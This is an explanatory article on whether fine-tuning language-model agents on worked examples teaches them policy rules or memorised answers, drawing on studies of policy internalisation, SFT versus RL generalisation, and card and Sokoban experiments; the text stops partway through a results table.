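# Why fine-tuning on worked examples can teach a model answers instead of the rules behind them

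## What is the difference between learning a rule and memorising its answers?

A language model is a neural network that predicts the next token of a text, where a token is a word or part of one. What it learns is stored in its weights, the billions of numbers that training adjusts. Companies now use these models as agents, for example in customer service, where they look up and change bookings. These agents have to follow rules about refunds, fees and which requests to refuse. A policy document sets out such rules, and the simplest way to make a model follow it is to put the whole document in the prompt before every customer's question.

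Long prompts cost money. *Analyzing and Internalizing Complex Policy Documents for LLM Agents* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports that policy documents take up about 35% of the input in *τ-bench* (2024), a simulated test of customer-service agents, and puts some real policy prompts at around 50,000 tokens. Prompts also can't cover every case, because written policies have gaps. The agent in *PolicyBank* (2026), which revises its understanding of a policy from feedback, looks up single entries as it needs them because loading them all into the prompt does not scale. Developers therefore try to train the rules into the weights, so that the model keeps following the policy after the document is removed from the prompt. This is called internalisation. A model that had learned the rules themselves could also handle cases that nobody wrote down. But training often teaches a model the right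 answers without the rules, and on ordinary cases such a model behaves the same as one that has learned the rules.

### The training methods

The most common method is supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which developers train an existing model further to reproduce given responses to given inputs. The training data are demonstrations, or worked examples of correct behaviour. For an agent, a demonstration is the full record of a task: the reasoning, the tool calls (such as commands to a booking database) and their results. Reasoning steps written out before the answer are called a chain of thought.

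SFT adjusts the weights so as to lower a number called the loss. For an input x and a reference response made of tokens y₁, y₂ and so on, it is

loss = − Σₜ log p(yₜ | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁)

where p is the probability that the model gives to each token of the reference response, given the input and the tokens before it. The sum is the negative log-probability of the whole response. A token to which the model gave a 50% chance adds 0.69 to the loss, and a token at 99% adds 0.01. For agents, Liu and colleagues count only the tokens of reasoning and tool calls, since the results come from the database. The formula contains no term for the rule. Any change in the weights that makes the reference response likelier will lower the loss, whatever route the model takes to that response.

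Reinforcement learning (RL) doesn't need a reference response. The model attempts a task many times, a reward scores each attempt, and training makes the high-scoring attempts more likely. The reward can depend only on the outcome, such as whether the fee is correct. Continued pretraining trains the model to predict the next word across whole texts, as in its original pretraining, but on chosen material such as paraphrases of a policy or questions and answers about it.

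To find out what a model has learned, researchers test it on cases it has not seen. In-distribution cases are drawn the same way as the training cases, and out-of-distribution cases differ from them in a specified way. *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes* (Chu, Zhai et al., 2025) uses a card game in which the model must combine the values of four cards into an equation that equals 24. During training, the jack, queen and king all counted as 10. New hands under that rule were in-distribution, and hands where they counted as 11, 12 and 13 were out-of-distribution.

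### A baggage rule

The airline policy in *τ-bench* includes a rule for checked bags. The free allowance depends on the customer's membership tier and on the cabin. In economy a regular member gets one free bag per passenger, a silver member two and a gold member three; basic economy and business have allowances of their own. Each extra bag costs $50. In dollars,

fee = 50 × max(0, bags − allowance × passengers)

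Suppose a silver member books economy seats for two passengers with five bags. The allowance covers four of them, and the fee is $50.

The booking software does not check this sum, so the agent must enter the correct number of paid bags. Liu and colleagues counted Claude-4-Sonnet among the best models of the time, but they reprint a run in which it got the number wrong. A silver member flying alone in economy had one bag on the booking and asked to add another. The second bag was free, but the agent entered it as a paid one. The agent had the full policy in its prompt, so having the text of a rule does not guarantee that a model will apply it correctly either.

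A model trained on several thousand past bookings, with no policy in the prompt, may have learned to compute the formula, or it may have stored a fee for each combination of tier, cabin, passengers and bags. With three tiers, three cabins, one to five passengers (the policy's limit per reservation) and zero to ten bags, there are 495 combinations, and a few thousand varied bookings could cover nearly all of them. Nobody could tell from the model's answers on ordinary bookings which it had done.

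Then the airline cuts the silver allowance in economy from two bags to one. The two passengers with five bags now have two free bags between them and owe $150. A model that computes the fee will give $150 if it can take in the new allowance, while one that has stored the old answers will still give $50.

### Four tests of knowing a rule

Liu and colleagues tested trained agents on ordinary tasks and on three less ordinary uses of the same policy. Applied to baggage, the tests look like this, with a silver member travelling in economy throughout:

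| Test | What the model faces | Correct answer | Answer from stored fees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task completion | A new booking of a familiar kind: three passengers, eight bags | $100 | $100, if training covered the case |
| Policy referral | A question about the policy: how many free bags per passenger? | Two | None |
| Policy override | A note in the prompt that the allowance is now one; two passengers, five bags | $150 | $50 |
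| Policy substitution | A different policy in the prompt, with no free bags and a $40 charge for each; two passengers, five bags | $200 | $50 |

Task completion requires only correct outputs on cases like those in training, which a good enough lookup table can provide. Referral requires the model to put what its weights encode into words. Override requires the model to change the allowance without changing the rest of the calculation. A model that had learned to compute "bags minus two per passenger" would have learned a rule, but it might still fail override because the two is fixed in its weights. An override failure alone therefore does not prove that a model has stored answers case by case.

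Substitution differs from the other tests because a model that never saw the old policy can pass it. It measures whether, after training, the model can still set the old rule aside and work from a new text. In experiments by Liu and colleagues, agents trained only on demonstrations learned to complete ordinary tasks but scored at or near zero on referral, override and substitution.

Right answers also cannot logically prove which rule a model has learned, however many there are. *Can Language Models Explain Their Own Classification Behavior?* (Sherburn, Chughtai and Evans, 2024) gives the example of a model that sorts strings by whether they contain the word "lizard". Perfect scores would fit that rule and the rule "contains 'lizard' or 'zyrpluk'" equally well, as long as the invented word never appears in a test. Testers can only widen the range of cases until the rival rules look far-fetched.

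### Using a rule without being able to state it

People follow grammar rules they can't state, and something similar happens in models. Sherburn and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3, an OpenAI model from 2020, to label strings of five words according to simple rules. On ten of the rules it labelled at least 95% of test strings correctly, including strings altered to mislead it. When the researchers asked it to state the rule, it failed in all 200 instances, and after further training on correct explanations it still scored 0% on seven of the ten rules. It had learned some rules less reliably than the 95% suggests. When the researchers left one kind of alteration out of training, it stayed above 90% on only three rules, though when they left out another kind it did so on all ten. But for at least some rules, it followed the rule across a wide range of strings and never stated it correctly. GPT-4,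 with examples in its prompt and no fine-tuning, stated its best rules 72% of the time, against 7% for GPT-3, so part of the failure was probably due to the older model being poor at describing anything.

Later models show the gap too. In *Beyond Prediction*, Liu, Wan and Liu (2026) gave four models prompts containing 100 or 200 labelled examples, after checking that only one rule fitted them. The models labelled 67% to 83% of new cases correctly. The researchers also asked each model to state the rule, then applied that rule to the same cases. The stated rules gave the correct label for 50% to 63% of cases, compared with 50% for guessing. They typically listed nearly every attribute in the data as relevant.

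They then trained a smaller model to state such rules. The share of its statements that were fully correct rose from zero to 96%, while the accuracy of its direct predictions fell from 64% to 50%, no better than chance. Training on both skills together brought both to 97% or more. The experiment shows that a model can gain the ability to state a rule while losing the ability to apply it. It does not directly show what happens to a rule stored in the weights, because the model had to infer these rules from examples in the prompt.

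If a model can't state a rule, that is still some evidence that it hasn't learned it. In *HERO'S JOURNEY*, Zheng, Misra and colleagues (2026) built text games with hidden rules, such as which weapon defeats which guardian, and scored models separately on acting and on stating the rule. Models that did better on one tended to do better on the other, with a rank correlation of 0.54, where 1 is perfect agreement. Some models acted fairly well while stating almost nothing correctly. On one task, their success depended on the odds of getting the answer by copying an item from the examples rather than on how much the examples revealed about the rule, so copying is the likelier explanation there.

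A model can state a concept's definition correctly and still fail to apply it. In *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025) asked seven models to define concepts such as an ABAB rhyme scheme. The definitions were right 94.2% of the time, but when the models had to produce an example of a concept they had just defined correctly, they failed in 40% of cases. The models were of the GPT-4o generation, so the rates are dated, but the gap is the reverse of GPT-3's.

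Fine-tuned models can sometimes report what they have learned. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) describes an experiment by Plunkett and colleagues, who fine-tuned GPT-4o to choose between options using randomly generated weights for their attributes. The model could then report those attribute weights accurately without looking at its own choices. *Introspection Adapters* (2026) calls such reports unreliable in models not trained to give them, and *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) suggests that fine-tuning may have stored a fact about the model's preferences separately from the process that makes the choices. Similarly, an agent could state the rule "two free bags" using one part of its weights and produce the fee using another.

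### Three meanings of "memorise"

Disputes about whether SFT "memorises" are hard to follow because researchers use the word for at least three things.

In the narrowest sense, memorising means reproducing training text. *Extracting books from production language models* (2026) looks for long, nearly word-for-word passages of books in the output of commercial models. *FictionalQA* (2025) uses a common check, which is to give a model the beginning of a training passage and see whether it continues exactly. Models often learn the facts in a text without being able to continue it exactly. An agent that had memorised its bookings in this sense could reproduce an old conversation with a customer. Chu and colleagues define memorisation as near-exact copying, but their card game tests whether a model still succeeds when the rule changes.

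Memorisation can also mean relying on a surface cue, which Bansal, Pruthi and Belinkov (2022) call heuristic memorisation in *Measures of Information Reflect Memorization Patterns*. In one of their experiments, a network must tell the digits 0 to 4 from the digits 5 to 9, but all the low digits are green and all the high ones are red, so the network learns the colour. Similarly, if silver members in the training data seldom travelled with many bags, a model could learn that "silver" means "no fee". Such a model need not store any bookings, and it does well on new ones as long as the cue holds. *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning* (2025) reports a case in which OpenAI's o3 solved a visual puzzle with the rule "delete the most frequent colour". This rule picked out the right shape in every example because the grey template happened to have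 the most cells.

The third meaning is fitting only the cases that training covered, as the table of 495 fees does. *Case-Based or Rule-Based* (2024) contrasts this case-based reasoning with rule-based reasoning. Neural networks can go beyond case-based reasoning. In *Transformers Can Learn Rules They've Never Seen* (2026), a small network learned how a row of zeros and ones changes from step to step, using training data that left out certain patterns. Methods that guess from similar known cases got 0% of the left-out patterns right, while a simple classifier could recover the correct answers from the trained network's internal states 94% to 100% of the time.

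A model can also store cases and learn a rule at the same time. In *On Memorization of Large Language Models in Logical Reasoning*, Xie, Huang and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned two models on puzzles about knights, who always tell the truth, and knaves, who always lie. Their memorisation score is the share of puzzles that a model solves but then gets wrong after a small change. A model that solves 90 out of 100 puzzles, and only 40 of those 90 after the change, scores 0.5, which is about what the researchers found on the training puzzles with eight characters. When they swapped the roles, so that knights lied, accuracy fell almost to zero. Yet the same fine-tuning improved the models on puzzles with more or fewer characters than any in their training set, even when the training examples gave only the answers.

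## What happened when agents were trained on worked examples of a policy?

Liu and colleagues at the University of Illinois and Amazon trained two models on artificial policies, with up to 30,000 demonstrations per policy, and then removed the policy from the prompt. More demonstrations made the agents better at their tasks in nearly every comparison and worse in none. But agents trained only on demonstrations could not answer questions about the policy. Agents that had first learned to answer such questions by training on policy text lost most of that ability as the number of demonstrations grew.

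The researchers conclude that SFT "tends to hard-code task solutions" instead of helping a model understand the rules. Their scores partly support this, but the model may instead have forgotten the policy text or lost the habit of answering questions.

### An artificial policy

Researchers can't double the complexity of a real policy, such as an airline's baggage rule, while holding everything else constant, so Liu and colleagues built CC-Gen, which generates policy documents from templates. It also produces the databases, the tools for searching them, the customers' requests and the correct actions for each request. The experimenter chooses the number of databases and tasks and how deeply the rules branch.

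The documents look nothing like an airline's. One sample policy sets three global values (30, 60 and 7) and describes three layers of records, each record with eight numbered attributes. The agent can perform five tasks. To finish the fourth, it looks up one record and passes five numbers to a tool:

1. the largest of attribute 1, 76 and 65
2. the third global value times 8
3. how many of these four exceed 50: attribute 8, attribute 7, the third global value and 22
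4. the largest of the second global value, 50 and 66
5. the remainder when attribute 8, the first global value, 98 and 90 are added up and divided by 100

For a record whose attributes 1, 7 and 8 are 80, 40 and 55, the correct answer is 80, 56, 1, 66, 73. The second and fourth numbers are 56 and 66 for every record because they depend only on the global values. A model could learn to write them without learning the policy's rules for calculating them.

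Workflow depth is how many nested if-else conditions determine a number. The baggage rule has a depth of two, since it branches on membership tier and then on cabin. Models did much worse at greater depth, even with the whole policy in the prompt. With five tasks of five numbers each, Qwen-3-32B, an open model from the Chinese company Alibaba, completed 82% of requests at depth one and 53% at depth three. Claude 3.5 Sonnet fell from 75% to 6%. Adding databases made little difference. A smaller Qwen model scored 91% with three databases and 88% with ten.

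These success rates count a request only if every action in it is correct, so one wrong number out of five is a failure. In one setting, the smaller Qwen model completed 23% of requests but got about 58% of the individual numbers right. A model that scores near zero can therefore still get many individual actions right, which matters for the override results below.

### Training without the document

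In each demonstration, the researchers replaced the policy with an identifying code such as #P12301. After training, they prompted the agent to answer using the previously learned policy with that code. The code is meant to cue the agent to recall the right rules. In a real service, another program would choose the code for each customer.

The researchers prepared the reasoning in the demonstrations themselves, so the models never saw a wrong step. They trained separate models on 1,000, 5,000, 10,000, 20,000 and 30,000 demonstrations. With five tasks in the policy, the share of requests completed was:

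| Model and workflow depth | Policy in prompt, no training | SFT on 1,000 | 5,000 | 10,000 | 20,000 | 30,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-32B, depth 1 | 0.07 | 0.04 | 0.80 | 0.95 | 0.97 | 0.98 |
| Qwen-2.5-32B, depth 2 | 0.04 | 0.03 | 0.23 | 0.31 | 0.47 | 0.59 |
| Qwen-2.5-32B, depth 3 | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.14 | 0.26 | 0.32 | 0.52 |
| Qwen-3-32B, depth 1 | 0.82 | 0.03 | 0.41 | 0.55 | 0.71 | 0.78 |
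| Qwen-3-32B, depth 2 | 0.62 | 0.02 | 0.18 | 0.23 | 0.35 | 0.42 |
| Qwen-3-32B, depth 3 | 0.53 | 0.01 | 0.13 | 0.17 | 0.31 | 0.36 |

More data did not lower the score in any of these rows or in the six other settings with three, eight or twelve tasks. The trained agents had no policy in the prompt, and they could not have guessed that a task calls for the largest of attribute 1, 76 and 65. The gains therefore came from learning about the policy.

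Learning was slow, though. At depth three, Qwen-3-32B scored 0.36 after training on 30,000 demonstrations with flawless reasoning, compared with 0.53 when it simply had the policy in its prompt. SFT was a large improvement for the older Qwen-2.5-32B, which could barely use the policy when it was in the prompt.

Oddly, the model that was better at following a written policy ended up worse after training, at every depth. Liu and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning hurts a stronger model more because it disturbs reasoning habits that already work. One of their experiments supports this. When they trained Qwen-3-32B on 30,000 demonstrations with reasoning it had written itself, it scored 0.46 instead of 0.36. (They label the policy in that experiment differently, but its other scores are identical to those at depth three.) So some of the shortfall came from the style of the demonstrations rather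 than the difficulty of the rules.

### Questions about the policy and changes to it

The researchers ran the referral, override and substitution tests on Qwen-3-32B, with five tasks at depth three. For referral, they asked the agent about details of the policy, such as how to compute one of the numbers. Another language model graded each answer from 0 to 5, and the table rescales the grades to run from 0 to 1.

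The experiment compared agents trained by supervised fine-tuning (SFT) alone with agents that first went through continued pretraining on paraphrases of the policy, questions and answers about it, and worked scenarios. The second group is labeled "policy text first" in the table.

| Test | Policy in prompt, no training | Training | 1,000 | 5,000 | 10,000 | 20,000 | 30,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
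| Referral | 0.76 | SFT alone | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Referral | 0.76 | Policy text first | 0.59 | 0.31 | 0.23 | 0.20 | 0.13 |
| Override | 0.53 | SFT alone | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Override | 0.53 | Policy text first | 0.09 | 0.12 | 0.17 | 0.22 | 0.25 |
| Substitution | 0.53 | SFT alone | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.02 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Substitution | 0.53 | Policy text first | 0.07 | 0.06 | 0.08 | 0.06 | 0.05 |

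The most striking result is that referral fell from 0.59 to 0.13 while the same agents got better at ordinary tasks over the same range of data. More than half of the drop came between 1,000 and 5,000 demonstrations. Using a language model as judge adds some error, since it may mark down a correct answer for its style. But it gave 0.76 to the untrained model with the policy in its prompt, which shows that it can score good answers highly, so grading error is unlikely to explain so large a fall.

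The row compares five separate agents that also differed in their training before SFT, and this confound is harder to dismiss. For each agent, the researchers included as many demonstrations in the policy-text stage as they later used for SFT. The agent in the last column therefore saw its 30,000 demonstrations twice, first mixed with policy text and then on their own. Demonstrations also made up a larger share of its mixture than they did for the agent in the first column.

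The zeros for SFT alone don't show a loss of such knowledge, because those agents had never seen the policy in words. A zero on referral also doesn't prove that an agent has no rule, since the GPT-3 models that Sherburn and colleagues trained followed some rules they could not state.

Substitution only requires the agent to read the new policy in its prompt. Before fine-tuning, every policy was new to Qwen-3-32B, and it completed 53% of requests at this difficulty. After SFT, it completed between 0% and 2%. Training on one policy had almost eliminated its ability to follow a different one provided in the prompt.

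This happened very early, after 1,000 demonstrations, when the agent scored 0.01 on both a new policy and the policy it was being trained on. It had few complete solutions that could have interfered with the new policy. It may have had half-learned ones, which a strict success rate would not show, but the result looks more like general disruption than an old rule overriding a new one.

An agent could fail the override test by ignoring the change in the prompt and giving the old numbers, or by making mistakes because the prompt was unfamiliar. The comparison score of 0.53 is identical to the score on ordinary tasks, so it was probably copied from there rather than measured with a changed prompt.

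### A small test on realistic tasks

Liu and colleagues also tried SFT on the retail section of *τ-bench*, where the rules resemble a real shop's. They simplified the test so that the customer states every requirement at the start. Qwen-3-32B attempted 500 training tasks with the policy in its prompt, and they kept its 282 successful attempts as demonstrations.

With the policy in the prompt, the untrained model completed 26.96% of the test tasks. After SFT, without the policy in the prompt, it completed 23.48%. These percentages match 31 and 27 successes out of 115 tasks. A difference of four tasks in a single run could easily be due to chance, so the result does not show that SFT made the model worse.

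The result also doesn't show that SFT taught the policy. Liu and colleagues give no score for an untrained model without the policy, and the rules of a shop are much easier to guess than a rule from their artificial policies, such as "the third global value times 8". An agent needed thousands of demonstrations of those artificial policies before it could complete many requests. It seems unlikely that 282 demonstrations were enough to teach the retail policy. More likely, the model could complete a fair number of retail tasks from general knowledge.

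### Did the demonstrations hard-code the answers?

The task scores are evidence against hard-coding, if that means storing an answer for every case. In the second task of the sample policy, one number is the average of two attributes, a global value, and 63. Each attribute takes about a hundred values, so there are around 10,000 possible pairs. A model trained on 10,000 demonstrations spread over five tasks would see about 2,000 for this one, yet Qwen-2.5-32B completed 95% of all requests at depth one after training on 10,000 demonstrations. Unless the test reused records from training, the model must have been calculating the answers.

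Hard-coding could also mean that the agent learned the calculation as a fixed routine, which it can run on a familiar request but can't describe or change. This reading is more plausible, but two other explanations are possible. One is forgetting, in which later training overwrites what the model learned from the policy text. Liu and colleagues mention "interference and forgetting" as a danger for stronger models. The other is that, after thousands of examples in which reasoning and tool calls follow a policy code, the agent may respond that way to anything that mentions a policy, even a plain question whose answer is still in its weights.

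| Result | Hard-coded routines | Forgetting | Loss of format |
|---|---|---|---|
| Referral falls with more demonstrations | Expected | Expected | Expected |
| Referral is zero after SFT alone | Expected | No prediction | Expected |
| Override improves with more demonstrations | Unexpected | No prediction | No prediction |
| Substitution is near zero | Expected if old routines intrude | Expected if the model forgot how to follow a written policy | Expected |
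| General instruction following is unchanged | Expected | Expected if the forgetting is narrow | Expected if only policy prompts are affected |
| Referral holds up when SFT includes policy questions | Unexpected if SFT itself is to blame | Expected | Expected |

The override scores don't fit the hard-coding explanation well. If each extra demonstration made the routines more rigid, agents should have become worse at changing them. Among the agents that trained on policy text first, override rose from 0.09 to 0.25 while success on ordinary tasks rose from 0.16 to 0.47. Override therefore stayed at about half of ordinary success, with no downward trend. The agents trained by SFT alone scored zero on override throughout, which is consistent with rigid routines but can't show whether more data made them more rigid.

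To check for general damage, the researchers used IFEval, a set of 541 prompts with instructions that a program can verify. Qwen-3-32B scored 0.44 before training. After SFT alone it scored between 0.42 and 0.47, with no trend. Chance would produce about that much variation on a test of this size.

IFEval can detect a broad loss of format. *InstructReplay* (2026) describes three models fine-tuned on 9,600 short factual questions and answers. Their typical response to an IFEval prompt shrank from 190 words to 20, and one model wrote a single sentence when asked for a letter to a friend. On instructions about structure or specific content, the pass rate fell by at least 55 points. The policy agents showed no such changes, so they were still answering ordinary requests in ordinary prose.

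IFEval can't rule out a narrower format problem, limited to questions about the policy, because none of its prompts mention a policy. Fine-tuning can tie a skill closely to the format in which the model practised it. *How Output Format Confounds Data Quality and Capability in Instruction Tuning* (2026) reports on models trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another, with the answer in one of four formats. Training in one format raised accuracy by 41 to 46 points in that format and by close to zero in the other three. An agent that practised its policy only through tool calls could fail a written question about it for the same reason.

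In a more informative variant, the researchers mixed the material from the policy-text stage, including its questions and answers, with the demonstrations in a single round of SFT. Referral then fell from 0.68 with 1,000 demonstrations to 0.61 with 30,000, whereas agents trained in two stages had dropped to 0.13 with 30,000. So neither SFT itself nor a large number of demonstrations is enough to destroy the ability to answer questions about a policy. The content and timing of the other training data make a great difference.

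This variant can't distinguish forgetting from loss of format, because the mixed-in questions would prevent both by refreshing the content of the policy and giving the model practice at answering. They may also make the referral test too easy. The training questions covered every branch of the conditional rules, so many of the test questions could have been very similar to them. Liu and colleagues attribute the higher score to SFT memorising patterns that help with such questions. A model can memorise the answers to questions about a rule just as it can memorise the answers to bookings. The mixed agents were also slightly worse at the tasks than those trained in two stages, completing 42% against 47% with 30,000 demonstrations.

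### Erased or only hidden

These results don't include the tests needed to separate the explanations. *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic* (2026) points out that a low score at one moment can't show whether a model has lost knowledge or just can't access it. In earlier work, a different prompt or brief training on a few old examples sometimes restored a lost ability. In *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models*, Zheng, Cai and colleagues (2025) call it "spurious forgetting" when a model keeps its knowledge but loses the link between that knowledge and the task. They found that the first steps of training on a new task can break that link. The steep early fall in referral would fit this pattern, although ordinary forgetting is often steepest at the start too.

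One test would be to train the policy agent that scored 0.13 briefly on questions about another policy. If referral recovered, the agent had kept the rules and lost only the format. If it stayed low, the rules were probably gone. A control could replace the 30,000 demonstrations with the same number from an unrelated task. If referral fell just as far, the drop would not be specific to demonstrations of this policy. Reading the failed answers would also help, since an agent that replies to a question with a tool call has a different problem from one that confidently states a wrong rule.

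A related study suggests that scores of zero are not inevitable. In *Multimodal Policy Internalization for Conversational Agents*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained a smaller Qwen model on policies that involve images, including one with 24 rules for choosing among 13 tools. After SFT on demonstrations with reasoning, the model scored 54.5% on ordinary requests under this policy and 38.7%, about 70% of that score, when the prompt changed some of the rules.

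Wang and colleagues also measured referral differently. They had a judge score how well the reasoning that the model wrote while doing its tasks matched the policy, rather than asking the model questions. The SFT models scored 7.7 out of 10 on the tool policy and about 3.5 on two harder ones. This method avoids the problem of format, but the demonstrations contained such reasoning, so a model could reproduce it by rote. The models and policies differ too much from those of Liu and colleagues to tell how much of the gap in results comes from how referral was measured.

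Another result from that study supports the format explanation. When Wang and colleagues put the tool policy back into the prompt of the model they had trained on it, the model's score dropped from 54.5% to 42.3%. The policy text agreed with the demonstrations, so no old rule conflicted with a new one, but the prompt no longer looked the way it had in training. The same change lowered the score on one of the two image policies and slightly raised it on the other.

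All the main scores from Liu and colleagues come from single runs, so small differences between them are unreliable. Large differences, such as 0.53 against 0.02 on substitution, are more reliable, but those on the three policy tests come from one model and one level of difficulty. The artificial rules also have no purpose that a model could understand. A model might use its knowledge of luggage to describe or adjust a limit on free bags, but nothing in pretraining explains why attribute 1 should be compared with 76 and 65. Demonstrations may therefore teach a real business's policies better than these results suggest.

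## Why does a fine-tuned model keep using the old rule when it is told a new one?

The best-supported explanation is that the rule in the prompt never changed during training. If every training prompt contains the same rule, a model can get every answer right without using the prompt's statement of it, and it keeps applying the old rule when the prompt gives a new one. Changing the rule from one training example to the next prevents most of these failures. Some others occur because the new rule requires calculations that the model never practised, and training on demonstrations that include the reasoning helps more with those.

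Most of the evidence comes from games, where researchers can change one rule and leave the rest alone. Games are also easier for the model than the policy tests, because the rule stays in the prompt throughout.

### One hand of cards under two rules

In GeneralPoints, the game of making 24 from four cards that Chu and colleagues used, the prompt gives the values of the jack, queen and king. The test raises them from 10 each to 11, 12 and 13. Take a hand with an ace (worth 1), a 3, a king and a 6. Under the training rule, one solution is

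(10 × 3 − 6) × 1 = 24

With the king at 13 the same formula gives 33, and the model needs a different one:

(13 − 1) × (6 ÷ 3) = 24

A model can fail here in two ways. It may keep counting the king as 10 and write an equation that equals 24 but uses a number that isn't in the hand. Or it may count the king as 13 and then fail to reach 24. Chu and colleagues show an example of the second failure for this hand, in which the model lists the king as 13 and answers (1 + 6) × 3 + 13, which equals 34. Only the first failure comes from keeping the old rule, but the success rate doesn't distinguish between them. Every test hand also contains at least one face card, so the model has to calculate with card values above 10, which never appeared in training.

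The other task, V-IRL, is navigation through real city streets. The model gets route instructions and a view of its surroundings, either in words or as photographs, and chooses each move. During training it chose turns by compass direction, such as north or southwest. In the test the prompt allowed only left, right, slightly left and slightly right. In one published example, a model that had been through heavy SFT was given a route that began with a right turn "to face northwest". It copied out that instruction correctly and then chose northwest. The instruction already said to turn right, so a poor sense of direction can't explain the mistake.

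### Scores under the changed rules

Chu and colleagues first trained a Llama model with 11 billion parameters by SFT on the old rules. From that shared starting point they continued with either more SFT or RL, using the same amount of computation for each. These are the scores under the new rules:

| Task | Shared starting point | After more SFT | After RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cards, in words | 11.5% | 3.4% | 15.0% |
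| Cards, as images | 11.2% | 5.6% | 14.2% |
| Navigation, in words | 80.8% | 1.3% | 91.8% |
| Navigation, with photographs | 35.7% | 2.5% | 45.0% |

The navigation scores count single steps. If mistakes were independent, a model that got 80.8% of steps right would finish about 12% of ten-step routes, and one that got 91.8% right would finish about 43%. With photographs, the model completed no more than 1% of routes under either method. Strict marking does not explain the 3.4% in the card game, because a hand counts as solved if any of several attempts succeeds, and a checking program reports each failure to the model.

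RL's gain on the card task was small and depended on giving the model repeated attempts at each hand. In a separate comparison, RL added 0.48 points with one attempt per hand and 5.99 points with ten.

RL also needed SFT to begin with. When the researchers applied RL directly to the original model in the card game, every run failed because the model wrote long, rambling answers from which the program could not extract an equation. Too much SFT was also a problem. One navigation model had trained on the old directions until it got fewer than 1% of steps right under the new ones, and RL did not restore its score. The RL results in the table therefore come from a model that had received some SFT but could still respond to a changed rule.

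Chu and colleagues concluded that SFT itself, rather than the data, causes the problem. They based this on another experiment with the card game, in which the training examples included wrong attempts and the checker's messages about them. The model still got worse under the new rule. But the jack, queen and king counted as 10 in all of those examples too, so the experiment varied the steps to the answer but not the rule.

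The printed prompts for the new rule also contradict themselves. The task description counts the face cards as 11, 12 and 13, but the answer template a few lines later still counts them as 10. If the tests used this text, the model received conflicting instructions, and 10 was the value it had been trained on. This could not explain why SFT lowered the score and RL raised it, since both models received the same prompt, but it may have made the SFT result look worse than it should.

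### Prompts that never vary

Lin, Sang and colleagues (2025), in *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization*, repeated the card experiment in text form with two other models, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B. They added Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto marked squares on a grid but cannot pull them. The models trained on 3,981 examples, each pairing a position with the right move ("up", "down", "left" or "right"), all from six-by-six grids with a single box. The test puzzles were no harder, but the prompt renamed the moves, for instance as 1, 2, 3 and 4, so a model only had to write "1" instead of "up".

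SFT produced the same collapse. Success under the new rules typically rose briefly and then fell to nearly zero, except for Qwen on the card game.

To find out what was going wrong, Lin and colleagues measured validity, the share of answers that follow the new instruction, whether or not they solve the puzzle. In Sokoban with numbered moves, an answer is valid if it is one of the four numbers. If the right answer is "1", meaning up, then "3" is valid but wrong, and "up" is invalid even though it names the right move. In the card game, a valid answer gives the face cards their new values and contains a legal formula. Validity started high and dropped quickly during training, which means SFT took away the models' existing ability to follow a changed instruction.

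Some parts of a training prompt change, such as the position or the hand, while others stay the same, such as the names of the moves. The researchers' explanation is that only the parts that change help to predict the answer. A model that reads the king's value from the prompt can have the same loss on every training example as one that always uses 10, so training does nothing to keep the model reading it. This explains why a model can stop reading the rule, but why it actually does so is less certain, because the researchers inferred the shortcut from the model's answers and did not trace it inside the network.

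The same thing could happen with the baggage rule. If every training prompt gives silver members two free bags, a model could learn to answer "two" without using the number in the prompt.

### A new rule in the prompt and the old rule in the scoring

Low validity shows that a model is breaking the new instruction, but the model may be following the old one or may just be confused by an unfamiliar prompt. Lin and colleagues separated these possibilities with what they call a fake environment, in which the prompt contains the new rule but the scoring still follows the old one. In the Sokoban version, the prompt asks for numbers, but the program accepts only "up", "down", "left" and "right". A confused model should fail here as well, while a model that ignores the new instruction should do about as well as it did in training.

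| Model trained on answers alone | Familiar cases | New rule, scored by the new rule | New rule, scored by the old rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, Sokoban | 0.98 | 0 | 0.93 |
| Llama, Sokoban | 0.92 | 0 | 0.90 |
| Llama, cards | 0.71 | 0 | 0.68 |
| Qwen, cards | 0.61 | 0.23 to 0.25 | 0.01 |

In the third column, the Sokoban moves have new names, and the face cards all count as 5 or all count as 7. The first three rows show clearly that these models kept almost all their skill but used it as if the prompt had not changed.

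On the card game, by contrast, Qwen almost never solved a hand using the old values after being told the new ones, so reliance on the old rule can't be its main problem. But it solved far fewer hands than it had when the old values applied. It seems to have picked up the new rule at least some of the time and then had trouble finding an equation.

The same test would help explain why the policy agents that Liu and colleagues trained failed policy override. Scoring the agents' responses against the unchanged policy would show whether they were still giving the old answers.

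### Which remedy fixes which failure

If unchanging prompts cause the problem, varying them should fix it. For each Sokoban example, Lin and colleagues picked four random words and stated in the prompt which move each word stood for. For the cards, they used several sets of face-card values, such as 8 for all three, or 7, 8 and 9. The tests used different values, though one included a 7, which had already appeared in training as the value of a jack.

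They also tried demonstrations with a chain of thought, first on their own and then together with varied prompts. The RL models for comparison started with ten steps of SFT on the reasoning examples. Each cell gives the success rate for Qwen and then for Llama. First, Sokoban:

| Training | Familiar puzzles | Moves renamed as numbers | Moves renamed as mixed symbols | Two boxes | Two boxes, larger grid |
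|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers alone | 0.98 / 0.92 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 0.35 / 0.30 | 0.19 / 0.08 |
| Answers, varied prompts | 0.91 / 0.91 | 0.89 / 0.91 | 0.84 / 0.85 | 0.33 / 0.18 | 0.09 / 0.12 |
| Chain of thought | 1.00 / 0.99 | 0.80 / 0.43 | 0.22 / 0.21 | 0.57 / 0.58 | 0.28 / 0.24 |
| Chain of thought, varied prompts | 1.00 / 0.99 | 0.98 / 0.95 | 1.00 / 0.99 | 0.58 / 0.58 | 0.40 / 0.30 |
| RL | 0.90 / 0.43 | 0.69 / 0.28 | 0.55 / 0.10 | 0.36 / 0.05 | 0.10 / 0.02 |

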